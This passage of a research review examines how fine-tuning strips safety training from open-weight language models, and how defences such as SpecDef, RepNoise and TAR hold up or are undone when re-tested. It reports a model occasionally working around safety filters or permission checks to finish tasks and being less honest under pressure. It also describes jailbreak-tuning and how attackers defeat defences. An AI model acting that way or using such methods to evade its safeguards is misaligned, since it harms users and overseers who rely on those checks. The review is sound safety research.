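Two sets of experiments support the idea. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones (forwards) and later copies to imitate earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny. With safety data and the smallest Llama 2, for instance, the error between the first two copies was 0.273 backwards and 0.281 forwards.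 These errors are measured on different texts, so part of the gap may arise because an earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

The other experiments are closer to an attack. The researchers trained Llama 2 and a small Gemma on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were returning to an earlier state. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in copies of one small model that had been through more pretraining.

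The theory simplifies a great deal. It assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main limitation. It also treats the three datasets as a single pool that the model compresses all at once. In practice, the model trains on the attacker's examples last, and the order of training matters.

The compression account has more trouble explaining why tampered models don't simply return to their pretrained state. In the TamperBench results for Llama 3, the post-trained versions lost their refusals but kept the ability to answer questions properly, which they had also learned from comparatively little data. The attacker's examples may have preserved that ability, since they also show questions with proper answers. If so, the content of the new examples matters as well as the sizes of the datasets. The compression account plausibly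 explains why safety training is easy to disturb, but it can't be used to predict how many examples an attacker will need.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a guardrail is more fragile when its safety data resemble the data used for later fine-tuning. Meta has not published its safety data for Llama 2, so they built their own guardrail on the pretrained model, using general conversations and up to 7,774 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the task data. They then trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar and a random selection.

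When the later task was harmless, safety training on the least similar data usually held up best. With 5,000 safety examples, the high-similarity model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of test requests after later training on a general set of instructions, compared with 39.7% for the low-similarity model. Mixing safety examples into the later training lowered these rates to 27.7% and 17.3%, the largest gap between the two models. There were exceptions, such as when a random selection of only 1,000 safety examples did worse on the same task than both the high- and low-similarity selections.

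Against openly harmful training data, similarity hardly mattered:

| Safety data used | Before later training | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 examples, most similar | 21.7% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 examples, least similar | 21.3% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 examples, most similar | 7.0% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 examples, least similar | 6.7% | 69.7% |
| All 7,774 examples | 3.3% | 64.0% |

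The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity, but the effect was small. After the attack, the model with 1,000 safety examples was no safer than the one with none, and the model with all 7,774 still answered 64.0% of the harmful requests. Even this small benefit conflicts with the results of Ji and colleagues, whose models ended up worse with more safety training. The two teams used different data and measures of harm, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical. Neither team found that increasing ordinary safety training makes a model durable.

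How closely the fine-tuning examples resemble one another may also matter. Hsiung and colleagues found that a set of very similar harmless examples weakened refusals more than a set chosen for its resemblance to harmful data. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model adapts so closely to a narrow set of examples that it loses other behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from loss of refusal, in which a model helps when someone asks for something harmful.

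Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by training models on code with security holes. In a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Because the code was identical, the misbehaviour must have come from what the examples implied about their author's intentions.

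The effect also occurs in fairly large models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, and that narrow training switches it on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all drew on the same small set of patterns in the original model's internal activity. When the researchers blocked those patterns throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.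 Because the experiment works in both directions, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the explanation as contested, however, and cites evidence that the measured effect changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different grader or threshold. Some of what looks like misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. But if bad behavior and refusal both depend on small parts of the network that already exist before fine-tuning, it makes sense that a few examples can change so much, because they only have to select among things the model can already do.

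### What tests of a model's answers cannot certify

Bakman and colleagues prove that questioning a model before release, however thoroughly, can't show whether its guardrail is durable. They call a model aligned if it never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones, and robustly aligned, for a given set of new training data, if it still gives none of them after one adjustment of any size to its weights on those data. According to their theorem, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned, and no amount of questioning can distinguish such a model from a robustly aligned one.

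The proof depends on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Take two successive layers of a network that multiply their input x by the tables of weights W₁ and then W₂. Choose any invertible table A, and replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output is unchanged, because

W₂A⁻¹ × AW₁ × x = W₂W₁x

The effect of further training does change. In the simplest case, each table is a single number equal to 1, and A is a number a. The layers become a and 1/a, and their product is still 1. Now let training make one adjustment of size α, and let g be the slope of the error with respect to that product. The new product is

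1 − αg(a² + 1/a²) + α²g²

The bracket equals 2 when a = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10. The second model therefore responds about fifty times as strongly to the same small adjustment, even though no question could distinguish the two models beforehand. In a large network, A has many entries, and Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose them so that one adjustment on harmless data produces a particular forbidden answer. More entries allow more hidden behaviour. In a two-page summary of the paper, they say that one adjustment can release up to h − 1 forbidden answers, where h is the width of the hidden layer.

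The construction assumes a network with enough spare capacity and a designer who chooses A with the later training data in mind. It does not imply that ordinary training produces such models. To show that the problem can occur in real language models, the researchers deliberately trained two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to pass safety tests and then fail after one adjustment on 32 harmless examples. On one set of 500 harmful requests, the smaller model's safety score fell from 0.95 to 0.09, while the unmodified Llama model it came from stayed at about 0.97.

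Only some fine-tuning triggered the trap. Fine-tuning the smaller model on mathematics problems, which looked very different from the data used to set the trap, left its score at 0.92. According to the summary, the failure persists across step sizes, but in the full results it did not appear at the smallest of the three sizes tested.

Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether such extreme fragility arises naturally. Their theorem concerns what a test can certify, so it leaves open whether durable models exist. It also applies only to tests that look only at a model's answers. A developer can also examine the weights or, as TamperBench does, fine-tune the model and see what happens.

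### The limits of slowing an attacker down

A defender can also use the freedom to rewrite weights without changing answers, by picking weights that are hard to train. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study such defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and prove a limit on them.

Training works by repeatedly stepping downhill on the error. How large a step can safely be depends on the curvature L, which measures how sharply the slope changes from place to place. For the best possible method of this type, under favourable conditions, the number of steps needed is about

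√(2L × d² / ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. A defender can't do much about d, since a capable model is already close to being able to do most tasks. That leaves L. Multiplying the curvature by 100 makes even this ideal attack take about ten times as many steps, and in practice a large enough increase makes training unstable.

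Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It greatly increases the largest singular values of the model's weight tables, which determine how much a table can stretch its input, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Scores on ordinary tests changed by a percentage point or less. They applied it to a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had been trained to forget dangerous biology. Without SpecDef, the model could relearn enough in about 20 to 120 steps to score above 60% on a multiple-choice test. With a strong enough setting of SpecDef, every attempt at relearning wrecked the model. Ten earlier defences failed to prevent the relearning.

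But an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that if M is the largest stretching factor in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers can reduce it to M^(1/k). For example, a factor of a billion spread over four layers becomes about 178 in each. To roughly double the number of layers the attacker must add, the defender has to square the factor. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, any method that raises the curvature without limit has to act through the weight tables, so the same countermeasure works against all such methods.

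The test of how hard SpecDef is to undo used a model with 360 million parameters, which SpecDef had expanded to 876 million. Undoing the defence required a model about four, six or ten times larger than that, depending on the defence's strength. At the strongest setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average step time rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

Nobody has shown that the tenfold expansion holds for larger models. If it did, an 8-billion-parameter model that the defence doubled to 16 billion would grow to 160 billion under the attack. The weekend budget would still cover about 570 million training tokens, more than a thousand passes over a dataset of half a million tokens. The weights would fill 320 of the machine's 640 gigabytes of memory, but training all of them would take around 2,560 gigabytes, so the attacker would have to use something like LoRA or rent more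 machines.

SpecDef blocks fine-tuning for all purposes, including harmless ones, and the ability to adapt a model is a large part of why people want open weights. Rosati and colleagues recommend methods like SpecDef for preventing accidents and deterring attackers with little skill or money, but not as a guarantee against determined attackers.

### An upper bound on durability

Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, or to train a new one to imitate the protected one. Those attackers set a limit on every safeguard, whatever its design. Let C_defeat be the cheapest way to get a model of a certain capability without its safeguard, starting from the protected weights. Let C_train be the cost of training an equally capable model that never had the safeguard. Someone who has the protected weights is free to ignore them, so

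C_defeat ≤ C_train

The same reasoning applies to any other route an attacker could take. If another developer releases an equally capable model with a weaker guardrail, the attacker only has to remove that one. A safeguard on one open model therefore adds little protection while competing models have none.

The weekend budget is already enough to train a small model from scratch. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the budget would cover a model with about 2 billion parameters, trained on some 43 billion tokens. No safeguard on a model of that ability can survive the weekend against an attacker who can find the data and knows how to train a model, because they could train an equivalent without it.

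For Chinchilla itself, the bound is about 1,070 weekends, or $1.8 million at a rental price of $4.50 per processor-hour. The true cost would be higher, since this leaves out staff, data and failed runs. In theory, a safeguard on a model of that size could withstand hundreds of weekends of work. That margin will shrink as improvements in computing and training methods make it less expensive to train a model that matches the released one.

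None of these results rules out a safeguard that can withstand an attacker with a fixed budget. Bakman and colleagues describe limits on what developers can learn from a model's answers. Rosati and colleagues describe limits on one family of defences, which might still stop an attacker who is short of memory or skill. The compression account gives a ratio between two effects but does not estimate the hours or dollars an attack would take. There is also no proof that any safeguard can withstand an attacker with a fixed budget. Rosati and colleagues know of no method that definitively prevents someone from training open weights for harmful purposes, so any claim that a safeguard will last a weekend has to rest on experiments in which people try to break it.

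## The argument that present alignment rests on prompts and moderation

If a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, perhaps developers have not made their models safe at all and have only surrounded them with rules and checks. The argument for this view goes as follows:

1. Safety training changes a model only thinly.
2. What stops a determined misuser is therefore the system prompt, the filters and the risk of losing an account.
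3. Those measures are outside the model, so they disappear when someone else controls the weights.
4. So developers have not made the model itself safe.

People often state this argument in terms of alignment, the effort to make a model act on the values its developers intend. The argument is mostly right about who can misuse a model, but there is much less evidence for it as a claim about what a model values.

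### One model under two names

The strongest support comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with them, describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

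The difference is in the guardrails around the model. When someone uses Fable 5.1, a detector monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic and helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked request instead. Fable 5.1 also passes research-level life sciences questions to one of the Opus models, according to Anthropic's release announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*.

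With these filters switched off, the model wrote a complete working exploit in 222 of 410 attempts, on a test built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Anthropic gives no hacking scores for Fable 5.1, because the filters intervened throughout the tests and left it performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The safety-trained weights have this skill and will use it, at least in a test of this kind, so the filters are what keep it from the public. A thief who copied the weights would have the skill too.

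The weights may still contain a guardrail. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards, but in another as relaxing certain safeguards for vetted customers. The test results fit the second description better, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

Anthropic also had a reason to put the limit outside the weights. It wants to sell security professionals and biologists abilities that it withholds from everyone else, and it could not serve both groups with one set of weights if it had trained abilities such as exploit-writing out of them. The comparison therefore shows only where one company chose to put a guardrail. A guardrail inside the weights may have been possible, though the removal experiments give plenty of reason to doubt that it would last.

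An advantage of a guardrail outside the model is that the provider can change it at any time. Anthropic's newer biology filters interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the ones Fable 5 launched with. The company applied them to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it corrected a model already in use without retraining it.

### What training achieves without a prompt

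Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and a little fine-tuning undoes it. But it can still work well on people who do not tamper with the model. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how well, because the company ran them without its production filters, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt it uses on claude.ai. The test requests covered 16 kinds of prohibited use in seven languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model helped with.

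| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

The system prompt eliminated about nine-tenths of Fable 5.1's failures, though it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from zero to 0.34%. But even without the prompt, Fable 5.1 handled almost 95% of the harmful requests acceptably, and some of the failures without it were mild. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

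Anthropic does not report how the model would have done without safety training, so the exact share of the 95% due to that training is unknown. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to more than two-thirds of the requests in an older, different test, which suggests that safety training contributes a lot.

The system prompt also depends on training for its effect. It is text at the start of a conversation, and a pretrained model may continue that text instead of obeying it. Post-training teaches the model to treat a sentence such as "decline requests for weapons" as an instruction, so it is misleading to credit the prompt alone for the safety that appears when a developer adds one.

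The trained behaviour was less reliable in long conversations than on plain requests, and someone determined to misuse the model will persist. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Without a system prompt, it did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The claude.ai system prompt helped close these gaps.

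### Whom the outer guardrails stop

Fable 5.1's filters seem to hold up well against people with only ordinary access. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. They got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they eventually obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan asked for 200 pieces of information, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two, both from the second group.

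Anthropic commissioned this work and published the results itself, and it concedes that the filters can be bypassed. Even so, Trajectory Labs spent longer than a 48-hour weekend on them, whereas someone with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in less than an hour on a single processor.

Prompts and filters do less to stop a determined misuser who is willing to switch models. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar point out in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that a government can train its own model and that a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune an open one. They argue that open models are already good enough for scams and disinformation campaigns. Fable 5.1's filters keep such a person from using Fable 5.1, but that may be little more than an inconvenience.

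The filters matter most for misuse that needs more ability than open models have, which probably includes finding and exploiting new flaws in well-defended software. Because open models trail the frontier by some months, a filter on a closed model gives people time to prepare. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using that time to strengthen likely targets, such as social media platforms and software with security holes, because they assume that models without guardrails will exist.

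### When someone else controls the weights

A provider can enforce outer guardrails only on a model it runs itself, so the claim that they disappear once someone else controls the weights is true almost by definition. Fable 5.1's detector reads the model's internal activity, but it is still separate software that the holder of the weights can leave out.

Someone can also copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. The original model's filters would not apply to the copy. Anthropic regards this method, called distillation, as a safety risk because whoever does it can release the copy without adequate guardrails. The company added new obstacles to distillation in Fable 5.1.

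Fine-tuning through a provider is an intermediate case, because the provider keeps the weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning could be trained to comply with harmful requests despite the companies' moderation. Outer guardrails such as moderation can evidently fail even when the provider keeps the weights.

Customers have since lost much of this access. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2 it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

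Fine-tuning of Claude seems to have ended. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened it to all customers in November 2024, and its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that offered it. Claude 3 Haiku is the only Claude model listed as tunable in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it in only one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon gave the model legacy status in that region on March 10, 2026, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and withdrew it on September 10.

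Google still publishes instructions for the service in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, but it may have been slow to extend the service to newer models. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down in June 2026 and that no Gemini 3 model was yet open to tuning. This is one customer's account, so it deserves little weight.

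These changes can't be assumed to be a response to the 2025 findings. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timeline or in the part of its email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Amazon retired Haiku along with many other ageing models. Fewer outsiders can now change the weights of a closed model, which reduces the risk, but the refusals are as easy to remove as before for anyone who still has access.

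### One layer of several

Narayanan and colleagues accept most of the premises but think the conclusion misses the point. In their view, alignment was never a viable defence against skilled or well-funded attackers, so it doesn't matter that such people can defeat it, and they judge it by its effect on everyone else.

Narayanan and colleagues' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that shifts a model towards answers that people prefer. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, could write homework essays but also repeated offensive stereotypes without provocation. Meta withdrew another early model, Galactica, within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They argue that RLHF largely solved this problem and made consumer chatbots possible. Users can still get offensive text from a chatbot, but they generally have to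 try.

They also think alignment helps against casual misusers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages. Most people use finished products and will not install and modify an open model. The company behind a product can watch for abuse and block the people responsible, so alignment only has to make misuse harder.

Narayanan and colleagues think that if each alignment failure can do catastrophic and irreversible damage, alignment resembles software security and panic would be appropriate. For a plain chatbot that produces objectionable text, they prefer to compare it with content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little harm and companies often react only afterwards. Compared with that, a model that can recognise a harmful request in advance is a big improvement.

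They wrote when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and they warned that the comparison with content moderation might stop working as AI systems gained autonomy. The comparison already seems a poor fit for a model that can write working browser exploits, since one successful attack could do serious damage before anyone reads the logs. But this doesn't undermine their main claim. They advise against relying on alignment at all for catastrophic risks unless someone finds fundamentally new techniques, and Anthropic's use of separate filters around Fable 5.1 is consistent with that advice.

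Another reply compares safety training to patching in computer security. Software companies fix flaws as they find them, and a new flaw doesn't show that the earlier fixes were worthless. Anthropic uses this language when it writes about finding and patching ways around its filters. The comparison works for a hosted model, where the company controls the software and the attacker is outside, but it works badly for open weights. Someone who has downloaded a model is in the position of a computer's owner, who can uninstall a patch.

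In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue instead that developers should treat alignment and capability control as separate goals. Alignment makes a model follow human intentions and values, and what those require depends on context. The same chemistry question may be fine from a teacher and alarming from somebody else, so attackers can present harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets hard limits on what a system will do whatever the context. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, which no explanation should unlock.

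Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, and filters do so by design. Changing the training data or unlearning could in principle remove a capability, though they cite evidence that unlearned knowledge often leaves traces from which it can return. They conclude that developers need controls in the data, in the weights and around the finished system, and they consider control of the training data the most robust for open-weight models.

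On this view, the argument is right that refusal training did not remove the dangerous capability, but wrong to call this a failure of alignment, because alignment was the wrong tool for removing it. Siddiqui and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits. They answer that a model whose judgement depends on context can always be misled by people who misrepresent that context. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove the dangerous parts without damaging the rest. They concede that complete removal may not be achievable, partly because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts, but they answer that making attacks harder still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

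The value of this second answer depends on how much it raises the cost of an attack, which the paper does not estimate. The paper's hard limits also conflict with the way Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1. A company that permanently removes a capability cannot offer it to vetted biologists or security teams, so commercial and defensive uses will push developers towards suppressing knowledge, rather than removing it, wherever it is useful to both attackers and defenders.

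### Removable refusals and superficial values

The conclusion that developers have not made the model itself safe combines two claims. The first is that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, which experiments have established for every ordinary open model that researchers have seriously attacked. The second is that the model's values are superficial, where "values" need only mean stable tendencies that guide what a model does in many different situations. The removal experiments show little about the second claim, though people often cite them as evidence for both.

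Retraining can change any trait that came from training. One of the TamperBench attacks ruined Qwen3-8B's performance on an academic exam, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had never really known chemistry or law. Destroying a trait by rewriting the weights shows that the trait was stored there, which nobody disputes.

A defender of the argument can reply that the ease of the change is what matters. If a person gives up honesty after years of coercion, the honesty may have been real, but if they give it up after ten minutes, one starts to doubt that it was. Fine-tuning on ten examples can remove a model's refusals. This is a fair point, but testing it would require measuring how many examples it takes to remove other habits learned in post-training, such as politeness or a preference for short answers, and the removal experiments do not provide that comparison. If those habits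 disappear just as fast, then speed shows only that the model learned something late and from little data. The compression account predicts roughly this, since it depends on the sizes of the datasets and does not treat values differently from other learned behavior.

Other evidence on how deep alignment goes is mixed. A model can still represent an answer as harmful while writing it, so its grasp of harm seems to extend beyond its opening words. The experiments with insecure code also suggest that models respond to apparent intentions and do not just copy text. But narrow training can bring out something like a bad character that was already present in the model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its values are good throughout.

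A better test of whether a model's values are superficial is to leave its weights alone and see how it behaves in situations its developers did not prepare it for. Narayanan and colleagues say that aligned models have some ability to recognise harmful uses nobody anticipated. Anthropic's reviewers saw something similar when they asked Mythos 5.1 to help with a covert influence campaign. The model worked on the legitimate messaging but would not write the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

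The same tests also produced less reassuring results. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and when it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed a system prompt that told it to assert something false. In fewer than 0.01% of the internal cases Anthropic monitored, it took actions such as working around a safety filter or permission check to finish a user's task. None of these results involved retraining, and they are better evidence about the model's values than the number of fine-tuning examples needed to break its refusals.

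An attacker with a weekend only needs to be able to remove a model's refusals, whether or not the model has deeper values. Resisting fine-tuning would not mean that a model had such values, because SpecDef, the defence that rewrites a model's weights to make them hard to train, would protect bad behaviour as firmly as good.

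## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning, and what happened when others tested them

SpecDef blocks both harmless and harmful fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried to block only harmful fine-tuning. Two of their defences, representation noising and TAR, appeared in 2024 with impressive results, and an outside team had re-tested both by December.

### Representation noising

Ordinary safety training seems to leave a model's harmful knowledge in place and teach the model not to use it, which would explain why a little fine-tuning makes that knowledge accessible again. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, who later led the work on SpecDef, Wehner and colleagues tried instead to remove the knowledge from the model's internal activity. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a change of goal, from keeping a model's answers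 safe to making harmful information hard to recover.

Each layer of a model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation noising (RepNoise) retrains a finished model until its representations of harmful text look like random noise. The training minimises

L = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. ℓ_ascent is the prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises that error, so the model gets worse at producing such answers. ℓ_noise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's representations of harmful text and random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The constants α and β set the weights of the last two terms. In practice, Rosati and colleagues replaced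 the divergence with a measure that is easier to estimate from samples and applied it layer by layer.

The noise term is needed because a model can become bad at writing harmful text while still representing it in full. Let X be a harmful text, Z the model's representation of it, and Y the output. The output depends on the text only through the representation, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z looks like the same noise whatever the text was, the right side is zero and the output can't reflect the text at all. Making the model bad at harmful answers lowers only the left side. Z may then still hold plenty of information for fine-tuning to exploit.

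Rosati and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three levels of intensity, and a classifier scored the results for harmfulness from 0 to 1. TamperBench uses a different grader, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. One rival defence was Vaccine, which trains a model to keep its representations close to the original ones when something disturbs them.

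| Defence | Before the attack | Mildest attack | Harshest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Extra safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine, stronger setting | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

In the fourth row, the defence failed against the harshest attack once the noise term was removed, which supports the argument about mutual information. The defence also had to change the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten layers during defensive training, the attacked model scored 0.72 or 0.73, no better than an undefended one.

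In tests by Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise had little effect on the model's useful abilities. Accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. It also withstood attacks involving subjects, such as violent crime, that the defensive training had not covered.

They reported that more data or more aggressive fine-tuning could still defeat it, and that it failed when the attacker's harmful questions came from a different collection than the defender's. The second failure is a serious weakness because a real attacker has no reason to use the defender's collection.

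### TAR

Another way to prepare a model for attacks is to rehearse them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presents a method for doing this, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Its main purpose is to keep a model from giving out knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

TAR begins with unlearning. It gives each token of dangerous text a fixed random direction, r(x), and trains the model's representation of that token, h(x), to line up with it:

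minimise 1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))| + (prediction error on harmless text)

The cosine is 1 or −1 when two lists of numbers point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The model's representations of dangerous text therefore become arbitrary, much as they do under RepNoise. On its own, this step lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning raised it back to an average of 61.6%.

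The rehearsal comes next. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

minimise λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces and E is the average over the attacks that the defender simulates. Each round of training has the following steps:

1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure at points along the way how far the safeguard has given way. This is L_TR.
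3. Work out which change would have left the attacked weights safer.
4. Apply that change to the weights as they were before the attack.

L_retain penalises the model for predicting harmless text badly or representing it differently from before, and the two λs balance the goals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a machine with eight GPUs from the generation before the H100.

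The measure of damage used in step 2 mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but models trained this way learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, and then it fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximized the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token of dangerous text, and the error stayed high for the whole simulated attack.

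The original TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests against 28 attacks, each a fine-tuning run with particular data and settings. Undefended Llama 3 answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. The TAR version answered 24.0% correctly before the attacks and an average of 31.3% after them, while no earlier method averaged below 57% after the attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

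A version of TAR that protects refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested RepNoise, and 74.5% of attempts succeeded, although that model was a version of Llama 2.

When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually lost much of its other knowledge too. The researchers consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. The loss could also hurt an innocent user whose training data included some restricted material.

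Self-degrading defences aim to make a model less useful if someone fine-tunes it for harm. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one called SEAM, which links harmful and harmless training so that each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Booster, a defence from 2024, instead tries to weaken the effect of harmful training on a model.

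### Re-running the original tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the two teams' own attacks, with small changes, on the defended models the teams had released. By their summary, the RepNoise team claimed that its model would still refuse over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Like both teams, they considered only fine-tuning, and they tested RepNoise mostly on cases that the original paper claimed to cover.

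Qi and colleagues first tested how much the RepNoise results depended on chance. Fine-tuning normally presents examples in random order, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. The code for testing RepNoise had this shuffling switched off, which made every run identical. The team switched it on and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found, but at two of the three levels of attack intensity, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as undefended Llama 2.

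The same thing happened with TAR. Of three attacks in the original paper, two had failed completely and one had raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%. The best run matters because an attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five attempts.

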